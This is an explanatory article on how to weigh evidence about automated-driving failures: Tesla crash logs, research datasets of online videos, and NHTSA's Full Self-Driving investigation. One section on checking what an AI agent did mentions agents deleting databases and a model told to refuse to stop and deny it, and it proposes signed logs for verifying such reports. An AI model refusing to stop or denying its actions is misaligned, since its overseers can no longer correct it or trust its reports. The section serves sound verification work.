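Around 8 pm on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. A security camera recorded the car going straight through a junction where it had to turn right. The driver, who was delivering food for DoorDash, told officials that FSD had been on and that he "passed out" while changing the music on the touchscreen, according to an affidavit that TechSpot describes.

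The security video fits at least two explanations: FSD failed to turn, or the driver took over and drove into the house. Telling them apart required the vehicle log. Tesla had some of this data almost immediately. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reported that by 22 June Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, had posted that the driver pressed the accelerator to 100%, reached 73 mph and was still pressing the pedal after the crash.

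Investigators downloaded the car's video, speed and pedal data with the driver's permission. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* gives this sequence from court records:

1. FSD signalled left, and the steering wheel began turning left towards a side street.
2. The accelerator went down, the wheel began turning right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where the victim lived.
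3. Within six seconds the accelerator was at 100%.
4. The car reached 73 mph, hit the kerb of the driveway, left the ground and struck the house.

The brake was never pressed and the car had no mechanical fault, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed the accelerator reading and put the speed at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. It also states that the driver had FSD engaged at the time of the crash, so the driver's account was right about that, but FSD had not set the speed.

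These two findings are compatible because pressing the accelerator doesn't switch FSD off, as Pearl noted in *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash* (2026). A post from Marquette University Law School, *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, compares Katy with the Benavides case, in which a jury found against Tesla over an earlier fatal crash. Evidence at that trial showed pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's cruise control but left its automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The post's writer wasn't certain that FSD works the same way, but thought calling the system overridden was "probably at least somewhat misleading".

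A log entry reading "engaged" or "overridden" is therefore not detailed enough, because a checker needs to know separately what controlled the speed and what controlled the steering. In Katy, for example, it matters whether the driver or FSD turned the wheel to the right, and the sequence of events in the court records doesn't show which did.

Pedal data also cannot show why the driver pressed the accelerator. Electrek interprets the data as a panicked driver hitting the wrong pedal, and argues that FSD contributed because its users often rest a foot on the accelerator to hurry the car through empty junctions. According to the affidavit, the driver had pressed the accelerator several times in that neighbourhood to go faster than FSD's chosen speed, which gives this argument some support. The driver's phone also had searches from May complaining that FSD was too timid. But a driver who had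 lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal might produce similar pedal data. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. The driver had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

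### What happened before the clip begins?

A TikTok video shows a Waymo beside a four-car pileup, then shows it driving away. Guessing Headlights' *Viral Video Shows a Waymo Near a Four-Car Pileup Before Driving Off* points out that ten seconds of footage can't show who caused the crash. The damaged cars faced opposite directions, and a Waymo that had caused such a wreck should have had more visible damage. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the Waymo was at fault, but only earlier footage could confirm whether it was.

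Earlier footage can also change how a reviewer interprets a log. In August 2025 a Cybertruck hit a concrete barrier where a Houston highway splits in two. The driver was allegedly using FSD, and Elon Musk replied that the logs showed the driver had disengaged it 4 seconds before impact. At 60 mph a car travels about 350 feet in that time. The driver might have caused the crash by taking over, or might have taken over because FSD was already heading for the barrier. The disengagement time alone fits both explanations, so a reviewer would need to examine footage of the approach to the split. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argues that the dashcam video shows something "more concerning" than Musk's reply suggests.

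Recordings of successful drives need the same scrutiny, because real footage can leave out failed attempts. Tesla's 2016 promotional video of a car driving itself used a route that the company had mapped in advance. Tesla engineer Elluswamy testified that the company repeated the run and that test drivers intervened several times, according to Tech Newsday's *Tesla engineer says self-driving video was staged*.

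### What vehicle logs leave out

Most new US cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, accelerator and brake data from just before a crash, about five seconds' worth in most cars now on the road. An independent expert can read this data with the owner's consent. But federal rules don't require the recorder to save whether driver assistance was on. It also saves data only after a hard enough impact, so it would normally have no record of a near miss like Rob Maurer's wrong-lane drive in Austin.

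The carmaker's own logs contain much more detail than a user's recording, but outsiders usually depend on the company to get them. After a crash in Moraine, Ohio, Tesla told regulators that it had recorder data, telematics and video, Electrek reported. Tesla then redacted the software version and the description of the crash as confidential. The Katy victim's lawyers said they wanted to analyse the data themselves, since Tesla is a defendant in their lawsuit. Disputes over access are common, and a company can release only the favourable part of a log, just as a user can trim a video.

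Sometimes the company's data shows that automation was in use when other sources don't mention it. A Tesla crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, killing its driver. No police statement or news report mentioned automation, but Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was "verified engaged", according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. Given the Katy case, investigators should check whether the driver was pressing the accelerator before anyone blames the software.

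Company records can also miss crashes. NHTSA believes a limitation during part of the period its investigation of FSD in poor visibility covered could have led to under-reporting.

### Checking what an agent did

A screenshot of an AI agent misbehaving proves very little by itself, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before taking the picture, or make a terminal window display whatever they want. The best check is to look for effects of the agent's actions elsewhere. If an agent deleted a database or sent an email, the hosting company or the recipient should have a record of it.

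Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that even a genuine transcript can mislead, because users may exaggerate, mistake an ordinary error for scheming, or post the results of an experiment as if they came from normal use. They score posts for credibility and suggest contacting the poster when more certainty is needed.

A share link shows that the exchange took place, but it may leave out custom instructions, memories from earlier chats or the tools the model could use. For example, a user could write "refuse to stop, and deny it if asked" on a settings page, and a model following that instruction would appear to be disobeying the user.

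Users can also regenerate an answer many times and share only the worst one. If a model gives a particular bad answer 2% of the time, a user who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. The link would still prove that the model can give that answer, but would make the answer look much more typical than it is.

Raw logs are the agent recordings most similar to vehicle logs. They list the agent's commands, the results and usually the times, so a reviewer can see whether the agent deleted a file before or after the user told it not to. But they are often plain text files on the user's own computer. Faking a long log used to be tedious because hundreds of timestamps, file names and error messages had to be consistent, but an AI model can now do most of that work.

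A cryptographically signed log would make such edits detectable. The provider would combine each entry with the hash of everything before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

H is a public hash function. The provider signs the latest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Changing, deleting or reordering an entry would change every later hash, so the signature would no longer match. To stop users from cutting off the end of the recording, the provider would also have to sign a closing entry with the total number of entries.

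The first entry could include the model version, the available tools and all the instructions. This would show whether the user had steered the model with instructions that a share link hides. Users who want to keep their instructions private could publish only a hash of the text and show the text itself to a reviewer later. The reviewer would hash the text and check whether the result matched the published hash.

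A signature does not prove that the log is true. The provider's servers receive the model's command and the result that the user's computer sent back, but these don't show whether the "production database" was an empty file the user set up for a stunt. The provider could also sign a false log or leave out entries before signing. Checking the log still requires outside records, as in Katy, where a security camera gave investigators a way to check the car's data.

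### Which checks each claim needs

When there are too many recordings to check them all, checking a random sample is better than checking the most popular ones. If 50 recordings are chosen at random from a set of 500 and 40 pass the check, roughly 335 to 445 of the full set would probably pass too.

| Claim | Car video | Agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it can happen | Genuine footage, place and date, what controlled speed and steering, the lead-up | Share link, signed log or outside traces, plus the instructions and earlier messages |
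| Recurrence: it happens again under known conditions | The same checks for each case, plus software version, hardware and road conditions | The same checks for each case, plus model version, tools and settings |
| Rate: it happens so often | Checks on all clips or a random sample, removal of duplicates, miles driven, reporting probability | Checks on all records or a random sample, removal of duplicates, sessions run, reporting probability |
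| Comparison: one system is safer | Everything needed for a rate, for both systems, with the same definition of failure and similar driving | Everything needed for a rate, for both systems, with the same definition of failure and similar tasks |

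## Research datasets built from social media videos

Several research groups have collected hundreds or thousands of clips and described them all in the same terms, hoping to learn what official records leave out. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues note in *SAVeD* (2025) that crash reports are mostly short texts that omit near misses, and that more than two-thirds of minor crashes are never reported.

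SAVeD is a University of Central Florida dataset of clips from cars with driver assistance. A script searched more than 300,000 videos for phrases such as "ADAS crash" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems) and "self-driving vehicle near miss". The researchers reviewed the results by hand and kept 2,119 first-person clips. Most came from YouTube, and others came from the Chinese platforms Bilibili and Douyin.

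| Category | Clips | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1,040 | The car filming is in a crash |
| Near miss | 602 | The car takes evasive action and avoids a crash |
| System error | 477 | Driver assistance makes a mistake and the driver takes over |

Annotators recorded up to 27 details about each collision or near miss, including the weather, the number of lanes, who was at fault and when the car began to avoid the crash. The system errors, most of which would never appear in a crash report, include missed signs, braking for no visible reason and failing to yield to emergency vehicles.

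The mix of clips differs greatly from the mix of events on the road. Of the clips that show a collision or near miss, 63% show a collision, although Zhai and colleagues write of a "vast number" of near misses missing from official reports. The searches favoured crashes, and the people uploading presumably did too. The researchers also removed footage of injuries to people or animals for ethical reasons, so the dataset can't show how severe these crashes tend to be.

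SAVeD also distributes links and timestamps instead of the videos, to comply with the platforms' rules. If a user deletes a post, nobody can recheck its labels against the video.

### Was driver assistance on?

Annotators judged this from the driver's behaviour (hands on the wheel, direction of gaze), captions such as "engaged FSD", and the car's model and year. They left out videos where the answer was unclear.

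The footage, the car's model and year, and the caption are all weak evidence of whether driver assistance was on. A dashcam pointing at the road doesn't show the driver's hands. The model and year show that a car could have had driver assistance, but not that anyone had switched it on. The caption is the uploader's own claim, and someone who has just crashed has a reason to blame the software. Dropping unclear videos from a dataset doesn't remove those with clear but wrong captions.

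The annotation scheme has two values for driver assistance, one for systems that allow hands off the wheel under supervision and one for systems that need continuous engagement from the driver. It has no value for "off" or for a case like the Katy crash, where the driver held the accelerator down while FSD was engaged. The annotators also had no vehicle logs that would have revealed such an override.

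The 477 system errors are better evidence than the 1,040 collisions, because the researchers counted an error only if there were visible signs that driver assistance was engaged and that a human was correcting it. They counted a collision if the car was equipped with driver assistance, even without signs that it was engaged, so some of those crashes may have happened during ordinary human driving.

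A collision that happens while the system is on may also be someone else's fault. In the paper's worked example, an oncoming car was driving the wrong way. The most common causes in the dataset are following too closely and improper lane changes, which Zhai and colleagues interpret as challenges for driver assistance. Some of these causes must describe what the other driver did.

The paper warns that the number of clips of each system error doesn't indicate how often it happens. Its interpretation of crashes is less careful. The share of crashes that happen on highways is 12.9 percentage points higher for hands-off systems than for systems that need continuous engagement, and the paper suggests that hands-off systems may struggle there. But several hands-off systems work only on highways, so their crashes would happen there even if they drove very well.

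### Time-to-collision from one camera

Time-to-collision (TTC) measures how close a near miss was. It is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction:

TTC = distance ÷ closing speed

If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the TTC is 2 seconds.

Test vehicles measure distance with radar or lidar. SAVeD has only ordinary video, so its method estimates TTC as follows:

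1. One AI model labels every pixel in a frame as car, pedestrian, road and so on.
2. Another model estimates how far away each pixel is.
3. The average over an object's pixels gives its distance.
4. The change in distance between two frames, multiplied by the frame rate, gives the closing speed.

Suppose the video has 30 frames per second and the car ahead is 20 metres away in one frame and 19.67 metres away in the next. The car gets about 0.33 metres closer in a thirtieth of a second, so the closing speed is about 10 metres per second and the TTC is again about 2 seconds.

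The method can work even if the model gets the scale wrong. If every distance is 20% too long, the closing speed is also 20% too high, and the errors cancel out in the TTC. Errors that change from frame to frame are much more damaging. If the second distance in the example is 10 centimetres too long, the TTC comes out at 2.9 seconds. If it is 10 centimetres too short, the TTC is 1.5 seconds. An error of half a percent in one distance can therefore make a risky moment look much safer or much more dangerous than it was. Smoothing over many frames, which the paper describes as optional, reduces this problem.

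A short TTC also doesn't always mean danger. An oncoming car in the next lane, 30 metres away and closing at 30 metres per second, has a TTC of 1 second by this method but will pass safely. The measure is most useful when someone has confirmed that the two paths cross. In one SAVeD clip, the TTC dropped below 1.5 seconds after an oncoming vehicle ran a red light, then rose again when the car swerved right.

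Zhai and colleagues also measured when cars began trying to avoid a crash. In the collisions, they began on average 1.07 seconds before impact, and in the near misses, mostly 1 to 3 seconds before the crash would have happened. Zhai and colleagues compare these figures with human reaction times for braking, about 0.8 to 1.3 seconds, and describe the near-miss figures as slightly faster.

These figures can't be compared with reaction times, because they are measured back from the impact, while reaction time starts when the hazard appears. A car that brakes 1 second before impact may have failed to respond to a visible hazard for 4 seconds, or it may have responded almost instantly to a child running out. Annotators could fix this by also marking the frame in which the hazard first becomes visible.

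### What the extreme value fit claims

Crashes are too rare to count in a small amount of driving, so traffic researchers sometimes estimate their probability from near misses. They might film a junction for several weeks, divide the footage into hours and note the shortest time to collision (TTC) in each hour. They then fit a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to these hourly values, because the most extreme values from large blocks of data tend to follow this distribution under fairly general conditions. Finally, they extend the fitted curve to a TTC of zero to estimate the probability of a collision per hour, even if none happened during filming.

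By convention the sign is flipped, so that the most dangerous TTC becomes the largest value. The probability that a value is at most *x* is then:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the position of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. A collision occurs when the value reaches zero, so its probability is 1 − G(0). When ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit, and if that limit is below zero, the probability of a collision is zero.

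SAVeD's fit for highway collisions has μ = −1.8, σ = 1.0677 and ξ = −0.558. Putting these into the formula gives a collision probability of 0.63%. The paper lists a value called *p* for each fit but doesn't define it. The same calculation reproduces all eight *p* values if they are read as percentages.

The model gives collisions a probability of 0.63%, although every clip in the set ends in a collision. This may be because the probability applies to short stretches of video, and each clip contains many of them. If so, the result depends on how much uneventful driving the researchers left in when they trimmed the clips.

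For near misses, the fitted probability is zero on every type of road. The highway curve, for example, stops at a TTC of about 0.26 seconds. This is because the researchers would have classified any clip in which the TTC reached zero as a collision. Estimating crash risk from near misses requires a sample in which a crash could have occurred.

Zhai and colleagues write that the method supports "probabilistic risk assessment" for future vehicles. With this dataset, it can't estimate risk on the road, even if the curve fits well, because the sample contains no ordinary driving. Suppose 50 of 10,000 hours of driving contain a dangerous moment and 5 of those end in a crash. If users post 20 of the dangerous moments, including all 5 crashes, then 25% of the clips show a crash. The risk per hour of driving is 0.05%, which is 500 times lower and can't be calculated from the clips alone because they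 don't include the total hours driven.

### Mistakes too small for a crash report

Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) of Zhejiang University studied less serious mistakes, such as weaving and abrupt braking, in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*. They searched YouTube, Twitter, Douyin, Bilibili and Youku with the same keywords, translated for the Chinese sites. They checked the first ten pages of results and continued for another five whenever a page had something relevant.

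The videos had to show the road, the steering wheel and the car's central screen. The screen often shows what the system has detected, which a dashcam view doesn't. The researchers excluded advertisements, company demonstrations and many normal drives. From 490 videos they produced 277 clips, each starting about 20 seconds before a mistake and ending 10 seconds after it. They describe the cars as Level 3, but the driver was supposed to monitor the system throughout and many search terms named Tesla, so most of the systems were probably Level 2.

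| Type | Example | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Risky lane change or route choice | Taking the wrong branch at a fork | 118 |
| Unstable lane keeping | Weaving, or drifting over the line | 85 |
| Emergency braking | Braking hard for an obstacle noticed late | 55 |
| Traffic violation | Running a red light | 19 |

Two researchers coded 50 videos and agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). Four students coded the rest, and the researchers reviewed their work. The high agreement shows that the categories were clear, but the videos may still have been atypical.

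The researchers then trained a model to predict the type of mistake from 15 variables, and used SHAP to estimate how much each variable influenced the predictions. The model was right 74% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common type. It was more likely to predict a risky lane change on rural roads, a violation on urban roads, and emergency braking in heavy traffic. Whether the car's screen showed an error, such as a misread lane line, was among the three most important variables for every type except violations.

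Xiang and colleagues conclude that rural roads and complex intersections are the greatest challenges for these systems. Their model can't establish that, because its training data included no normal drives. It predicts what kind of mistake a clip shows, given that there is one. A system could make very few mistakes on rural roads and still produce this result, as long as those few were mostly bad lane changes. The normal drives they discarded would have been a useful comparison group, though still a self-selected one.

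They do acknowledge that drivers may prefer to upload videos in which the automation is at fault and not themselves.

The clips didn't show drivers' faces, so in the second half of the study, online participants stood in for the drivers. Each watched one of 40 clips, either in full or cut off 0.4 seconds before the mistake, and imagined supervising the car. Only 61 of the 189 valid responses to the shortened clips included a prediction that something would go wrong. Participants who saw a full clip rated the situation as riskier than those who saw a shortened one (4.61 versus 4.01 on a 7-point scale).

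The paper's highlights state that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognize the risk, but the participants were viewers paid 50 cents to watch a video. They couldn't feel the car move and had nothing at stake. None of the 40 clips showed an uneventful drive. If a third of viewers would predict trouble in any video of automated driving, the 61 correct predictions don't show that anyone recognized the risk.

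### From clips to lists of failure types

Public videos have been most useful for finding out what goes wrong, which doesn't require a representative sample. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) provided an early example in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. They watched 32 videos of test drives, a little over 10 hours in all, covering nine brands of self-driving car. They compared the road in each video with the car's display, looking for differences such as a traffic light missing from the screen.

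Researchers found 71 situations in which the self-driving system's output was inadequate although nothing had broken, and sorted the problems into 16 types. Some are errors in perception or prediction, such as missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, or wrongly predicting where a pedestrian will go. Others concern traffic rules, the planned path, or whether the car recognizes conditions it can't handle.

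The researchers also classified more than 2,500 takeovers that companies had reported to California for 2021. Inadequate performance caused five times as many takeovers as hardware or software faults did. The broad categories were distributed similarly in the reports and the videos, which makes it less likely that the list only reflects what people film. The videos added detail, because companies' written descriptions were often ambiguous.

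The researchers judged that 62 of the 71 situations could have become dangerous if the driver hadn't intervened or other road users had behaved differently. But almost any traffic situation could become dangerous if other people behaved differently enough. The display is also imperfect evidence of what the software detects, since a car may detect objects that it doesn't draw.

Watching videos by hand is slow. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, automated the process:

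1. Software picks out the frames before and after a failure in which the scene changes noticeably.
2. An AI model that can interpret images writes an explanation of what went wrong.
3. A language model sorts the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results.
4. The language model assigns each video to a category.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on videos of kitchen robots for which experts had already written explanations and defined eight types of failure. The method recovered all eight types, but its explanations matched the experts' in only 76% of simulated videos and 57% of real ones, as judged by another AI model. A sensible list of categories therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation of a particular video is right, and the researchers warn that the models can produce plausible but incorrect explanations.

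The researchers also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The cars had human drivers, because no public collection of failure logs from self-driving cars was available. The resulting categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe cut-ins, closely matched a US government list of the situations leading up to crashes. This shows that the method can identify known types of crashes involving human drivers. It might do less well with failures peculiar to software, such as braking for a shadow.

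Models still misinterpret videos. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one model described a cyclist crossing the road when the real hazard was a pedestrian, and another missed a motorcycle coming the wrong way. A model trained on 80% of the clips in SAVeD identified the crash type correctly in only 34% of the test clips.

A list of failure types can improve a system even if nobody knows how common each type is. Gupta and colleagues found that an indoor robot often hit thin objects and blank walls. They collected 40,000 extra training examples in places with such obstacles, and training on them reduced the robot's failure rate from 46% to 18%. The same number of examples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

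### How the cars confuse other people

Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers, started using YouTube videos because developers released so little data, according to Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*. Brown and Eric Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) used public videos of Tesla's Autopilot and Google's self-driving car to examine how drivers interpret each other's movements. A later study with Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen covered 70 videos totalling 18 hours, mostly filmed by enthusiasts in the back seat. It analysed selected moments second by second instead of coding thousands of clips.

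University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. The car slows and the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. As the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger rolls down the window and shouts an apology.

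In one video, a family took a self-driving car's long stop as an offer to let them cross, but the car then moved. Brown argues that the car failed to interpret the family's signals. The video is stronger evidence of the family's misunderstanding than of the car's, because it shows how people responded to the car but not what made the software move the car. Nobody was hurt, so no crash report would mention the incident. If one did, it might read "vehicle yielded to pedestrians, then proceeded", which leaves out the misunderstanding.

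*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) reports that the cars in the videos most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping in the road. Sometimes they stopped for something as minor as a misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a junction. A stopped car can block a fire engine, even though engineers may regard stopping as the safe choice. Brown and colleagues therefore proposed designing the cars' movements around five things that people read as signals: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

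"Most common" here means most common among the recorded situations that the researchers considered unusual. People have no reason to notice a misplaced cone when a car handles it well.

The group has since done more of its own filming. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Hannah Pelikan describes riding self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and recording them from several angles. Brown filmed cars in the United States, where they hesitated at four-way intersections and then sometimes set off at the same time as another car. Researchers who film whole journeys choose the route and the day, but they don't start recording because something has gone wrong.

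### Cameras that record every event

A camera that runs all the time also captures ordinary events, because nobody chooses what to film. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (2025) used recordings of everyday driving to study how human drivers yield to pedestrians. Gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than where the rules made the right of way clear. That comparison depends on footage of ordinary, successful yielding, which hardly anyone would post on social media.

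The same approach could measure the hesitation that Brown describes. Suppose a fixed camera at a four-way intersection records 2,000 driverless cars, and 10 of them stall. The stall rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.9%. Researchers could also count stalls by human drivers at the same intersection, in the same weather, and compare the two rates. Similarly, cameras on school buses already record vehicles that illegally pass a stopped bus.

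The result would apply only to that intersection. Footage from a fixed camera also doesn't show whether a passing Tesla is using driver assistance, so the method works better for robotaxis, which are easy to recognize, than for customers' cars. Clips like the one of the family at the kerb are useful for deciding what to count, which has to be settled before choosing where to put the camera.

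## How NHTSA uses complaints and online videos

NHTSA can make a carmaker disclose how far its cars drove and what the software was doing during an incident, which researchers who study clips can't do. A complaint or video that proves little by itself may therefore lead to much better evidence if the agency opens a case.

### From complaint to recall

Anyone can report a suspected defect to NHTSA by filling in a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire (VOQ), better known as an owner complaint. The person doesn't need proof and doesn't need to have crashed. Staff at the agency's Office of Defects Investigation read the complaints alongside press reports and the crash reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order. A problem that looks serious can go through four stages:

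1. Investigators screen the reports. They look for several that describe the same fault, and they may contact owners or the police.
2. They open a preliminary evaluation, which is public. They ask the company for data and try to work out how often the fault occurs and how dangerous it is.
3. If they are still concerned, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, with more data and sometimes their own tests. This stage typically comes before a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).
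4. The company recalls the vehicles, which means telling the owners and fixing the fault for free. Companies usually do this without an order, but NHTSA can issue one if a company refuses. For a software fault, the repair may be an update that the car downloads.

NHTSA can close a case without a recall at the second or third stage, and a company can recall its vehicles before the agency finishes.

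NHTSA needs little evidence to open a preliminary evaluation. That seems reasonable, because opening one only commits the agency to asking questions. But it means an open investigation is weak evidence of a defect.

### How 58 reports opened a case on Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations under FSD, which includes errors like Rob Maurer's wrong-lane drive, is a good example because much of its paperwork is public. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 under the number PE25012 and announced it two days later, according to Carrier Management (2025). It covers about 2.88 million cars, every Tesla with FSD. NHTSA started with 58 reports:

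| Source | Reports | Reports of a crash | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Company crash reports (11) and media reports (3) | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Total | 58 | 14 | 23 |

Of the 44 reports without a crash, 41 came from owners and three from journalists. None came from companies, whose reports only cover crashes. The difference between sources was largest for cars that entered opposing lanes, where NHTSA had 18 complaints and two media reports but only two company crash reports. Most of these drivers presumably steered back before they hit anything, so crash reports alone would have made the problem look very rare.

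NHTSA had 18 complaints, one media report and six company crash reports involving red lights. Four of the reported crashes involved injuries. In at least some of the crashes, the car had apparently stopped at the light, then driven into the intersection while the light was still red.

The three media reports on NHTSA's list were articles in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes about trying FSD on the road. None was a social media clip. This may be because a complaint usually comes with an identifiable car, a date and an owner investigators can phone, while an anonymous clip often has none of these.

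Investigators also spoke to the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police before opening the case, because several of the red-light incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa. Random errors would be very unlikely to cluster this way. NHTSA had at most 25 red-light reports, and the US has roughly 300,000 intersections with traffic lights. If each report were equally likely to come from any of them, the chance of even two sharing an intersection would be less than 1 in 900.

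Such matches are more likely at busy intersections and when one driver hears about another's complaint. Even so, something about the Joppa intersection probably made the software fail. But a fault that shows up in one place is easy to fix there, and Tesla's action at Joppa wouldn't necessarily help anywhere else.

Because drivers remain responsible for violations under FSD, NHTSA is looking mainly at whether they get enough warning to prevent one. Some owners complained that FSD gave no sign of what it was about to do. They may well be right, but a startled driver can't reliably judge whether there was half a second or three seconds to react. The car's own data can show how much time there was.

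### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

When NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December 2025, it had 80 reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025): 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and four media reports. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) calls this a 60% jump, but the increase from 58 to 80 is 38%.

The increase doesn't show that FSD was getting worse. The letter lists each complaint's reference number, which NHTSA seems to assign in order of arrival. The 62 numbers span about 109,000, but 11 of them fall within a stretch of 1,250, which would contain about one if the complaints had arrived evenly.

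The case opened with 44 complaints, and the cluster starts at the 46th on the list, so it probably dates from soon after the announcement. By then, owners with similar experiences knew NHTSA was interested, which made them more likely to report.

Most of the letter asks for things that no owner could supply:

| What the complaints lacked | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles driven each month with FSD engaged, not engaged, suspended or in an unknown state |
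| Unpublished cases | Every related complaint, field report, claim and lawsuit that Tesla knew of, and how it had searched for them |
| Version | The car software, FSD software and map data at the time of each incident |
| What the car did | Logs, crash-recorder data, video and recordings of the central display |
| Warnings | Whether the car alerted the driver, and how long before the violation |
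| The lead-up | For crashes, a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation |

The timelines would be especially useful because an investigator could use them to tell a car that ran a red light by itself from one whose driver had pressed the accelerator. They have to include what colour FSD classified the light as, whether that was correct, whether the map data conflicted with it, which path the car planned to take, and how the driver used the steering wheel and pedals. Tesla also has to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

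NHTSA also wanted the FSD mileage of each car involved in an incident. If those cars had driven three times as far on FSD as the average car, their owners would have had more chances to see a mistake, and the cars themselves might not be unusual.

Even with all this, NHTSA won't get a true failure rate. It asked about violations that people had reported to Tesla or that Tesla otherwise knew about, but didn't ask Tesla to search the whole fleet's data for red lights that FSD had run. Dividing the known violations by the mileage would therefore give a minimum rate, which could be far below the true one.

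The 80 violations in NHTSA's reports are probably a small fraction of those that occurred. Tesla owners drove about 6.5 billion miles on FSD in 2024 and 2025. If all 80 violations happened in those miles, the rate is one per 81 million miles. Volunteers in the FSD Community Tracker had a critical disengagement about every 1,950 miles on version 14. They count more kinds of error than NHTSA does here, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly 40,000-fold difference. Checking a random sample of drives for violations, whether or not anyone had complained, would give a better estimate of the rate.

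NHTSA told Tesla to count every report separately, even when several describe the same incident. An incident is therefore counted twice if the owner complains to Tesla and later sues over it. Anyone using the total as a number of failures has to merge these duplicates first.

A company that fails to answer fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the daily penalty is not much of a threat to a company of Tesla's size. NHTSA can also go to court to compel an answer.

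### Tesla's requests for more time

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, it asked for five more weeks to answer every question except the first, which was about the vehicles it had made. Its reasons appear in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the first of four memos with this title.

Tesla had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and 8,313 records still needed manual review. Tesla could process about 300 a day, so the review would take 28 working days. It added that the Christmas holidays had taken up about two weeks and that answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time was "unduly burdensome".

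Tesla had yet to check 8,313 search results, which is not a count of suspected violations. Some of the results may describe the same incident, and the search would have missed violations that nobody had described using the search terms.

Tesla expected to process about 10 incidents a week once it had read the records, and warned that it would need a second extension. At that pace, even the 80 reports NHTSA already had would take eight weeks.

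NHTSA granted this request and three more:

| Date granted | What Tesla needed more time for | New due date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | All questions except the first | 23 February |
| 20 February 2026 | Vehicle data and video files | 9 March |
| 4 March 2026 | Tesla's own tests, and changes to the software | 13 April |
| 20 March 2026 | Timelines and assessments of crashes | 17 April |

To explain the second extension, Tesla said it couldn't know how many files it had to produce until it had finished its list of incidents. According to NHTSA's February memo, Tesla expected to finish the list on 20 February and then start retrieving the data and converting it into a readable format.

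The next two extensions also changed what Tesla had to send NHTSA. Under the 4 March memo, Tesla's answers about its tests and software changes only have to cover FSD (Supervised), although the original letter had also asked about older versions labelled "Beta". The 20 March memo allows Tesla to send a detailed written narrative for incidents where the agreed data isn't available. For those incidents, NHTSA would again rely on a written account, but from the company instead of the owner.

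Electrek reported that the first extension was supposed to be a "final accommodation" and interpreted the extension requests as part of a pattern of delay. The holidays and the overlapping requests are decent reasons for a few extra weeks but less convincing ones for three months, because NHTSA had given Tesla copies of the 80 reports and Tesla holds the vehicle logs. However, NHTSA had also asked for further cases from old customer complaints, and finding those is slow work.

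Public evidence was available much sooner. In February, while NHTSA was waiting for Tesla's files, a video that appeared to show FSD driving an owner toward a lake got more than a million views.

The last due date was 17 April 2026. After 14 months, the case still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, and there has been no recall. Meanwhile, Tesla has released FSD version 14.3, which is newer than any version in the original complaints. If NHTSA finds a defect, it will also have to establish whether the current software still has it.

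### Why the number of complaints doesn't predict the outcome

Three other investigations of Tesla have gone further or finished:

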